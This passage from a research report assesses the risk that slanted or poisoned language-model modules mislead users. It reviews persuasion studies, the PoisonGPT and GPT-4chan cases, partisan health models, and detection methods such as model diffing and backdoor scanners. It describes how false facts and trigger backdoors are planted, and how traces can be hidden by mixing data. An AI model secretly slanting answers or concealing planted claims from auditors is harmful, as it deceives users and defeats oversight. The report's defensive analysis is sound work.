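*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes a far larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the original shift.

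A knowledge card contributes a paragraph, so its effect on users may be closer to that of a fixed text than that of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message shifted readers' views by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively.

Models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% with others. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a large Llama model told to make up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The maker of a module may therefore have little to gain from inventing facts if enough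 true ones support the story.

Fine-tuning Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them detectably more persuasive. Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply from at least 12 candidates did help, raising the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9. The maker of a module can fine-tune it but can't control the software that picks between replies in someone else's system.

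Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections and published them in *Nature*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and ran further experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the candidate they supported and had a larger effect on opponents. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), which covers both this study and the one in *Science*, reports that opponents moved by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

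### When the user doesn't expect persuasion

Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Someone whose question is answered using a stranger's slanted module doesn't know where the content came from and isn't expecting persuasion. This user may be less wary, but the answer may also be less persuasive.

Many users seem to trust chatbots on politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults just after the 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% considered them accurate and 62% politically neutral.

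A model may not need to be told to persuade people in order to change their beliefs, if its answer contains the same facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the model present facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, and the effect was not detectably weaker than with the instruction. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence clearly differed from the standard one. The model was arguing against false beliefs, so the result may not apply fully to a module that promotes them.

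Models can promote false beliefs too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative, and those who spoke to it trusted AI more afterwards than those who spoke to the model that argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, but the operator of a system with a slanted module may never learn that its users need correcting.

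Presenting false health information as a chatbot's answer may make it more credible. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people true and false medical information. People could generally tell the two apart, but they found false information more credible as a chatbot's answer or a forum post than as a news article. The study measured credibility ratings, which may not predict whether people would follow the advice.

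Secretly instructing a model to take sides does not always change what its users believe. Luettgau and colleagues asked people to research subjects such as immigration and climate change with GPT-4o, and secretly instructed the model to support one side for some participants. Those participants' beliefs in true and false claims changed no differently from the beliefs of participants who used the ordinary model. A module trained on false claims might mislead people more, because it would present those claims as facts.

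### Eight weeks with a secretly slanted assistant

The strongest evidence for scepticism is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app and had 3,160 American voters use it for about four weeks to get used to it before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

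The hidden persuasion moved support for a UBI of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question measure, it had a small but statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary). At the end of the study, a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

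One reason for the difference was that UBI rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them, perhaps because they were short. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received a persuasive message at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

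This chatbot had to work UBI into conversations about other things, whereas a module affects answers to people who have asked about its subject. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial effect was about five times as large as the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion about UBI, and a little under half as large as the effect of the open conversation, though the topics differed.

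### Do warnings help?

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested with 3,208 Americans a short notice stating that models can be told to persuade people and may present information selectively. People who read the notice before talking to a persuasive model changed their attitudes about 48% less than people who didn't read it, and their trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

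Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra benefit, so operators could show a general notice without knowing which module is slanted or in which direction.

Warnings can also make people discount good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most economists hold. Telling people beforehand that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive. The strongest version of this warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots, unlike the notice Orchinik and Rand used.

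A warning before the conversation therefore seems to work better than noticing the bias unaided, which is what Fisher and colleagues measured. Timing may explain this, since their participants reported the bias only afterwards, and some may have noticed it too late to resist it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a warning in advance slightly reduced people's trust in AI-generated misinformation, and that adding debunking reduced it further.

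None of these experiments tested a label that names the module behind an answer and the module's creator. In a system like Knowledge Card, an operator could easily add such a label.

### How many people could one module influence?

Suppose an operator loads a module into a general chat app, and the module has a hidden slant on immigration. The measured inputs in this example come from the field experiment on universal basic income (UBI).

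| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Conversations per user each month | 30 | Assumed |
| Share of conversations about immigration | 0.3% | Measured by Velez and colleagues on their own app |
| Share of those conversations with slanted answers | 50% | Assumed |
| Change in support among people reached, low | 2 percentage points | Calculated from the measured effect of hidden persuasion |
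| Change in support among people reached, high | 21 percentage points | Measured for one openly persuasive conversation |

The low figure adjusts for people who never received the hidden message. The 1-point effect was an average over the whole group, but the instruction increased the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by only 51 percentage points, and $1/0.51\approx2$. The number of slanted conversations in a month is

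$$100{,}000\times30\times0.003\times0.5=4{,}500$$

If each of these involved a different person, the module would change the position of between 90 people ($4{,}500\times0.02$) and 945 people ($4{,}500\times0.21$). The true number could be even lower, because the 1-point effect behind the low estimate might be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues more polarised than UBI. If opinions moved back towards where they started, as they did in the British experiments, the high estimate would fall to between 340 and 400 people after a month.

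Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Primary elections raised the political share by about 20% in the states that held them. Even a small share of conversations can involve many people, because each person has many conversations. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs before the British election.

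A specialist tool needs far fewer users to have a noticeable effect. Suppose 500 journalists and researchers use an assistant for work on migration, also for 30 conversations a month, and 40% of those concern immigration. If half of these contained slanted answers, each person would have about six slanted conversations a month. Assuming the same effects as in the general app, the module would change the views of between 10 and 105 of them. That is about a ninth as many people as in the general app, which has 200 times as many users, and some of them write for a much larger audience. However, the repeated exposure might add little. In the field experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to bring up UBI had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

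Most published modules have too few downloads to reach even 500 people directly, so their influence would depend on whether someone with an audience installed them.

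## Has anyone published such a model, and how did the hosting sites respond?

People have openly published models trained on conspiracy theories, extremist forums and alternative medicine. The best-known disguised model, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by a security company. There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone secretly publishing a disinformation module to mislead real users, whether the module is always slanted or only when a hidden trigger activates it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a disguised module goes unreported until someone detects it.

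### The model that put Gagarin on the moon

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to certify where models come from. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. It answered questions on other subjects much as before.

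They made the change with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a model's weights directly. ROME finds the pattern of numbers that a phrase such as "first man who landed on the moon" produces inside the model, then adds a correction to one matrix so that this pattern leads to a different answer. The correction has rank 1, like the smallest possible adapter, and has little effect on other phrases because they produce different patterns.

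Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, and the scores differed by 0.1%. They took this as a sign that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but ToxiGen was easy for the altered model to pass because none of the questions concern the moon landing.

The researchers uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. They conceded that the trick relies on users mistyping the name, and that only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload under the real one. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact.

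The model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the page. Huynh and Hardouin attributed the removal to their having publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" broke the site's content policy. She also called Mithril's framing an advertisement for its product, though she agreed that current methods of examining models can miss important behaviour.

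Huynh replied that harm was unlikely because the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, GPT-J was not very capable, and hardly anyone would drop the "h" by accident. He was probably right, and the false fact was probably only shallowly implanted, given how badly direct editing did in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. Still, Hugging Face did not catch the edit on its own, and a publisher who meant harm would not have announced it.

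In September 2025 Mithril Security still listed the edited model on Hugging Face under its real name, beside another upload called "falcon-7b-backdoor". Hugging Face seems to have objected more to the false identity than to the false fact, which is reasonable if researchers are to study such models.

### GPT-4chan

A year before PoisonGPT, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained the same base model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan, which made its source clear, but also had bots use it to post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users.

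Hugging Face first restricted downloads and then disabled them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised both the training and the experiment with the bots. An honest label was not enough to keep the model online, although it is hard to know what Hugging Face would have done if Kilcher had only published the weights. Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan beat the original GPT-J on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions used in *Among Us*, so anyone who trusted that score would have thought GPT-4chan the more truthful model.

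### Neo-LLM and Enoch

The best-documented partisan models come from Mike Adams, the American owner of Natural News, a website that promotes alternative medicine and opposes vaccination. McGill University found that Adams owned more than 50 websites on subjects from vaccines to the collapse of society. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) reported that in December 2023 Adams promised a free language model on natural health by the end of March 2024.

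The Australian news site Crikey brought the resulting model, Neo-LLM, to wider attention in June 2025. Tangermann's summary of that report, *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, says the model was trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Promotional videos had tens of thousands of views, but the number of downloads was unclear. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Are Being Programmed to Spread Conspiracy Theories*, Adams has described the training material as "typically censored or missing from search engines and other LLMs".

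If one in twenty articles in a collection that size promoted the same claim about vaccines, the model would have trained on 5,000 documents supporting it. Slocum and colleagues usually needed about that many to plant a claim, though they wrote their documents specifically for that purpose.

Adams launched a successor, Enoch, around the start of July 2025, as announcements from the video platform Brighteon (2025) show. By November, Brighteon was offering it free as a website chatbot and as a 12-billion-weight file to download. Adams said it took about $2 million and two years of work. One company was also selling phones and laptops with Enoch preinstalled. People who own these devices don't need to get Enoch from a model hub, so download counts miss some of its audience, and removing the file from a hub would not affect those devices.

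The file on Hugging Face comes from a non-profit organisation, and its model card is only partly open, though not plainly deceptive. Consumer Wellness Center's *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m* describes a model for nutrition, natural health and disease prevention, built on an open model from the French company Mistral. The card names Adams as the project's leader and says the project aims to overcome a "pro-pharma bias found in nearly all base models". Anyone who knows Adams will understand what that means, but someone looking for a nutrition model may not. The card lists the training material only as science papers, transcripts, books and articles, without naming Natural News.

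The card also doesn't prepare users for Enoch's answers on other subjects. Around the launch, Brighteon published an answer from Enoch that called climate change a hoax and accused climate scientists of manipulating data. The prompt had asked it to explain why climate change was a hoax, so the example shows that Enoch would go along with a leading question, but not how it would answer a neutral one. Adams also chose the example, and there seems to be no independent test of Enoch's answers, so the size of its slant is unknown.

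Enoch's page showed 734 downloads for the month to mid-April 2026. That is a small number compared with popular models, though more than many uploads ever get.

Enoch is a complete model, but an operator could use it as a knowledge module. A router that chooses models by their descriptions might well send it questions about diet or disease, and the person asking might never see Adams's name.

### How a partisan label gets lost

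Other people have started to repackage Adams's models. The Hugging Face user etemiz offers another copy of Enoch, *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF*, which was downloaded 116 times in a month in spring 2026. Its short description credits the Consumer Wellness Center and praises the model as a step "towards alignment with humanity", but doesn't mention Adams, vaccines or the drug industry. Nothing suggests that etemiz meant to hide these things, but readers learn less about the model from this page than from the original.

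The label became still harder to see when a hobby project used Adams's earlier models to judge other models. *AHA Leaderboard* (2025) ranks language models by "AI-human alignment". Its maker asks each model about 1,000 mostly controversial questions, then uses two other models to compare its answers with those of a few models chosen as "ground truth". The maker included Adams's Neo models among these because he or she considers their viewpoints on health and herbs correct. A model therefore scores higher on health when its answers match those of models like these.

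The maker explains the method and admits that the ranking is somewhat subjective. But the page suggests that users pick a model near the top to be on the "safer side", and somebody who glances at the scores could easily mistake agreement with Adams for a measure of safety.

The same group trains its own models. etemiz made one of them, *Ostrich 27B*, by averaging the weights of two earlier versions, with an emphasis on medicinal herbs, fasting, religion and bitcoin. In the model card, etemiz reasonably argues that mainstream models underrepresent some kinds of knowledge, that people should be able to get another opinion in private, and that no current model is completely truthful. etemiz also recommends the model to parents who homeschool, and reproduces a passage the model wrote that hints at hidden facts about the moon landing. The model had 46 monthly downloads in July 2026.

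### A fake OpenAI page reaches the top of the charts

Audiences have been small so far, but a case from May 2026 shows how an unknown publisher can fake popularity, although the upload contained malware and no propaganda. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and linked to the genuine documentation. They added an instruction to run a file, which on Windows computers downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

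The page reached first place among Hugging Face's trending repositories in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer's researchers concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

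The maker of a slanted module could use the same methods. A high ranking would attract real users, and a copied model card would make the module appear to come from a reputable organisation. Digital signatures could expose the false identity, but they wouldn't help if the maker published under their own, unfamiliar name. A slanted module would also contain no password-stealing code for a security company to find.

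HiddenLayer also found six related uploads, named after popular models, that another account had published on 24 April, about two weeks earlier. Download counts, including the modest ones for Enoch, are therefore poor evidence of a module's trustworthiness or of how many people it has reached.

### Why a propagandist might not bother with a module

Someone who wants to spread propaganda with AI has easier options, most obviously writing it with an ordinary model. Even at Natural News, the organisation behind Enoch's training articles, at least one writer relies on general models. *White House Moves to Ban Open Source AI Models* (2026) describes its writer's daily use of the Chinese open models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to research, write and analyse information.

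CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, did something similar. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future found instructions to commercial chatbots left in the network's articles. By 2025, the company reported, CopyCop was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. An operation that hosts its own model doesn't risk a provider refusing its requests or closing its account. It also controls every article it publishes, whereas the maker of a shared module depends on strangers to install it and ask questions that draw out the disinformation.

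Text planted on the web can influence other people's chatbots without anyone having to install anything. The Pravda network, another pro-Russian operation, republishes propaganda across many websites that attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, estimated that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

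That figure probably overstates the everyday risk, because NewsGuard chose questions about stories the network was pushing. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The researchers blamed gaps in reliable coverage more than successful manipulation of the models. A chatbot searching the web may find little except planted pages on a subject that few trustworthy outlets cover.

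The purpose of such sites is also hard to prove. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* discusses an AI-written news site that published a detailed false story about small newspapers in Alabama. The writer suspects that the site exists to feed language models, partly because much of its content concerns Chinese interests, but a spam site run for some other reason could look much the same.

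For most operations, web pages therefore work better. They can influence search engines, chatbots and human readers at once, and may later end up in training data. A module is more useful to an attacker with a narrow target, such as a newsroom or a ministry that keeps its systems off the internet. Planted web pages can't reach the model there, and a specialist module may be its only source on the subject. Such an attack would also be unlikely to appear in public reports.

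### What Hugging Face forbids, and what it removes

Hugging Face forbids impersonation without consent as well as deceptive content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder cited the impersonation rule when removing a model that could imitate the Chinese president singing. The co-founder also argued that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of other software the model depended on. But the site kept hosting models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice.

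The removals came while China was blocking Hugging Face. The timing shows how quickly a decision about one political model can raise suspicions about the motives of whoever made it, but it doesn't prove that the company was trying to please Beijing. Moderators at a site with millions of uploads will treat some similar cases differently.

Hosting sites have mostly acted after complaints or publicity. Mithril announced its own deception, HiddenLayer reported the fake OpenAI page, and GPT-4chan was already notorious when Hugging Face cut off access. Relying on outside reports works fairly well for malware, because a victim or a security company will eventually notice the theft. People who receive slanted answers have less reason to complain, and may not know that a module was involved.

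A model may also keep circulating after one hub removes it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, organised to save thousands of models that the site was about to ban under pressure from payment companies. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Those models, which imitated real people's appearance, had a devoted following. An obscure history module would not, but Enoch has loyal supporters, and at least one of them already keeps a copy.

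### Where should a hub draw the line?

There are good reasons to let people publish partisan models. *Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 paper with the same first author as Knowledge Card, describes a system that connects a general model to small "community" models trained on text from particular political or cultural groups. In one mode, each community model comments on a question, and the general model turns the comments into an answer that covers several viewpoints. In another, the general model selects the community model that best fits a viewpoint the user has asked for. A hub that banned every model trained on one-sided text would remove the community models such a system needs.

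A hub that judged whether claims were true would also gain considerable power over public debate. Its staff might easily settle claims about the moon landing, but they would soon have to rule on disputed wars, new medical evidence and elections in countries whose languages they don't read. Governments and payment companies would know to pressure the hub over its decisions.

The case for stricter rules starts with the harm that false advice can do. A parent who gets false information about vaccines from a model on their phone may harm a child who had no say in choosing it. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, argues that makers of conspiracy chatbots can avoid strict regulation under the European Union's AI Act by claiming a neutral or educational purpose. He wants the law to classify such models as high-risk based on their behavior and training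 data, and to require audits and checks on their origin.

Judging a model by its function would catch one like Enoch even if its makers sincerely believe every answer. Hugging Face's rule covers *intentionally* deceptive content, and makers who believe the answers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training data is a worse guide, because it would also cast suspicion on the community models in *Modular Pluralism* and on a model that researchers had trained on propaganda in order to detect it.

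A hub can avoid some of these disputes by judging how a model is labeled instead of the opinions it expresses. It could require anyone who publishes a model on health or politics to name the main sources of its training text and to include that information with every copy. Adams could then keep Enoch online but would have to disclose whether its articles came from Natural News, and etemiz would have to repeat the disclosure. The rule would help users who read model cards more than people several steps away who see only a chatbot's answer. A publisher could also lie about the sources, and the hub's staff could not detect the lie by examining the weights.

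## Can a slanted module be detected before it is used?

Testers can question a module before anyone installs it, or run it beside its base model and compare the two, even without an honest account of the training text. They have more time than the supervisors in *Among Us*, which judged answers while the system was running. Current tests are fairly good at identifying the topic of a module's training, and some can recover individual false claims, but a one-sided selection of true facts is much harder to detect.

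### Questioning the module

The simplest test is to ask the module and its base model the same questions about contested subjects in the module's field, then check the answers that differ. For a module on European history, these subjects might include disputed borders, the causes of wars and the death tolls of famines. Many differences will be harmless, since a useful module should contain information the base model lacks.

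Software can easily ask a module enough questions that at least one slanted answer is likely, but recognising that answer is harder. If a module slants its answers to 5% of the questions in its field, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions get no slanted answer is $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at 59 questions. If it slants only 1% of its answers, the tester needs 299 questions.

General benchmarks miss a narrow slant, as they miss a backdoor, because so few of their questions touch on it. If five of MMLU's 15,908 questions concern a war that a module misrepresents, and the module gets all five wrong where its base model got them right, its score falls by 0.03 percentage points. For a model that scores about 70%, the choice of test questions gives a standard error of about 0.36 points, more than ten times that drop.

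A benchmark in the module's own field can miss the problem too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to sort prompts into harmless requests and attempts to hijack a chatbot. Some had a backdoor that made them label hijacking attempts as harmless when the prompt cited a certain internet standard. On the ordinary test set, average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% no matter how many poisoned examples the training data contained.

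### Fact-checking a module's output in bulk

A knowledge card writes a paragraph on any question, so a hub could generate thousands of paragraphs and check them with software. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they prompted their 25 cards with MMLU questions and scored the resulting texts with the factuality selector. The spread of scores differed from card to card. The team hypothesized that such scores could help people judge the quality of cards contributed by outsiders, but didn't test this on a malicious card.

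The idea is attractive because it needs few resources and nobody has to guess in advance which claims are false. But a low score is hard to interpret. A card trained on film reviews will probably write poor paragraphs about anatomy even if nobody built it to deceive, and the selector gives higher scores on subjects that Wikipedia covers well. It would be fairer to test each card on its own field and compare it with other cards in that field. A hub could also drop the half of the score that measures how faithful the summary is, since that doesn't show whether the card is slanted.

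The average score would still hide a narrow slant. Suppose a card's honest paragraphs score 0.8, its false ones score 0.1, and one paragraph in fifty is false. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.786, too little to notice. The checker should therefore read the lowest-scoring paragraphs. A false account of a well-documented event ought to be among them, but the selective vaccine text described earlier would not be.

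### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find out what the training changed. The best-known test of it on false claims is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an October 2025 study led by Julian Minder. The researchers took 10,000 pieces of random web text and ran the first few tokens of each through both the base model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they computed the average difference in the models' internal activity halfway through the network:

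$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts and $h_j(x_i)$ is the list of numbers that a model computes at position $j$. The differences did not cancel out, even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembled, the words for a model trained on false baking advice included "culinary". They also added a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, the baking model began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

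Minder and colleagues then gave these words and samples to a GPT-5 agent and told it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also question both models, but it had no hint about the subject.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with between one billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, by the method described earlier. The claims concerned five subjects, including the Kansas abortion vote and a drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Six other models had been trained on harmful material such as bad medical advice, six to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one to express a fondness for cats. A grader marked the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false-claim models, the agent had to identify the right subject to get a 2, and particular claims to score higher.

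| What the agent had | Models with a mark of 2 or more | Models with a mark of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activity differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

With the differences, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim and about 30 times as good at identifying the details. The top row is also one of the few measurements of how well questioning works by itself, and the result is discouraging. A hub's tester should do better than 39%, because the module's label suggests a field to ask about. If the label is false, the tester has little advantage over the agent.

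Diffing identifies the subject a module was trained on, but it can't show whether the training text was true. An honest module on the Kansas referendum would leave traces of Kansas and abortion just as a dishonest one would. Diffing is therefore most useful against false labels. If a module sold as "biomedical literature" shows strong traces of a party's election campaign, that is a reason to question its publisher. Diffing won't expose a slanted module labelled "European current affairs", because the traces will match the label.

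### Hiding the traces

The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so training could improve the model's predictions by shifting its activity toward that subject on all inputs. When the researchers cancelled the shift, the models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three they examined became slightly better at predicting ordinary web text.

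A publisher can weaken the traces by mixing in unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary web pages to 40,000 documents about the false claims, as few as 4,000 pages made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average for any of the three models tested. Mixing the data also made one small Llama model learn the false claims less well, but affected the other two much less. Using fewer false documents also made the traces fainter and the claims less well learned.

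Honest trainers also mix data, to keep a model from forgetting what it knew, so mixing is not evidence of malice. Real modules may also leave fainter traces than the test models did. Ordinary chat training left almost no traces, and training on a whole professional field left weaker ones that the method could still partly detect. A propaganda module trained on thousands of claims about a continent's politics would probably be closer to that field-wide training than to a model trained on one referendum.

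Newer methods have partly overcome the mixing problem. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used only the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token. It ran both models on ordinary web text, noted which tokens' scores had risen most from fine-tuning at each point, and counted which tokens came up most often. A model trained on baking claims gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of an article about something else. The increase is usually too small to change what the model writes, so a tester who only reads its answers would miss it.

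This approach found more relevant words than Minder's at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary pages per false document, and it helped the investigating agent more. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass over the text found words related to about a third of the biases. That result should be compared with human effort. Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing exercise with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

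### Recovering the claims themselves

A list of words such as "Kansas" and "amendment" doesn't give a fact-checker anything to check. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, describe a way to make the fine-tuned model write out what it learned. They removed the chat formatting and let the model continue from almost nothing, such as "The" or "It". At each step they changed the odds of every next token $x$ according to

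$$\log p(x)\ \propto\ (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\beta\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the calculation exaggerates the difference between the two models. With $\beta=1$, the usual setting, each token's weight is $p_{\text{tuned}}^2/p_{\text{base}}$. Suppose both models give the word "weather" a 20% chance, while "Kansas" has risen from 1% in the base model to 4% in the fine-tuned one. In the fine-tuned model alone, "weather" is five times as likely as "Kansas". The calculation gives them weights of $0.2^2/0.2=0.20$ and $0.04^2/0.01=0.16$, so "weather" is now only 1.25 times as likely. Once the model has written "Kansas", the same calculation raises the probability of whatever the fine-tuning taught it to write next.

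The researchers generated 50 short texts from each of the 20 false-claim models that Minder and colleagues had used, and had another model summarise the texts. They marked the summaries more strictly than Minder and colleagues had, requiring at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms for a score of 4. The new method averaged 4 or better on 16 of the 20 models, including all eight trained on the Kansas and FDA claims. The older method averaged 2.42 under the same rules and took about 48 minutes per model, compared with 17 seconds for the new one.

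This is the most promising of these methods for catching disinformation, because the slant appears without a trigger, the tester doesn't have to know what to look for, and the method produces statements that people can check. Anyone with access to a newspaper archive could quickly refute the false Kansas result. But for a module about a village council or last week's fighting, a checker might find nothing to compare the claims with.

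The method also recovered details that nobody had meant to plant. A fictitious expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in texts from all five subjects, as a baking researcher, an FDA committee chair and an archaeological chemist, among other roles. The model that wrote the synthetic documents had kept inventing her, and in four of the five collections she appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents. Training text that a propagandist generates by machine may contain similar repeated inventions. A tester who found the same invented professor in modules on vaccines, farming and elections would have good reason to suspect a common source.

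These 20 models were trained only on documents about their false claims, with no unrelated web text mixed in, so a hub would probably get worse results. But it usually takes thousands of documents to instill a claim firmly in a model, and that much repetition should also make the claim easy for a tester to recover. Passing remarks that appear only a few times each would be harder to recover, but also less likely to affect answers.

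A selective module is harder to detect, because a fact-checker will find no errors if every recovered statement about a vaccine is true. A person reading all 50 texts might notice that they list dozens of side effects and never mention a prevented death, but that takes judgement, and an honest module on drug safety might produce much the same list.

### Scanners built to find backdoors

Most adapter scanners look for backdoors, and researchers are now applying model diffing to backdoors too, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

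Lelle tested two kinds of scanner on 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones, all for the same small Qwen model. The behavioural scanner put each of about 20 phrases in front of known attack prompts and measured how often the adapter labelled the prompts harmless. The phrases hardly change a clean adapter's labels, but a phrase that resembles a backdoored adapter's trigger may change its labels substantially. When the list included a few phrases similar to the trigger, the scanner caught all 30 backdoored adapters and flagged none of the clean ones. Without those phrases, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic.

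The result depended on the trigger. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common English words, and the list contained nothing like it, one of the scanner's two measures failed completely, but the other clearly flagged two of three backdoored adapters. The alarm threshold set on the small model also worked on a Qwen model with seven billion weights.

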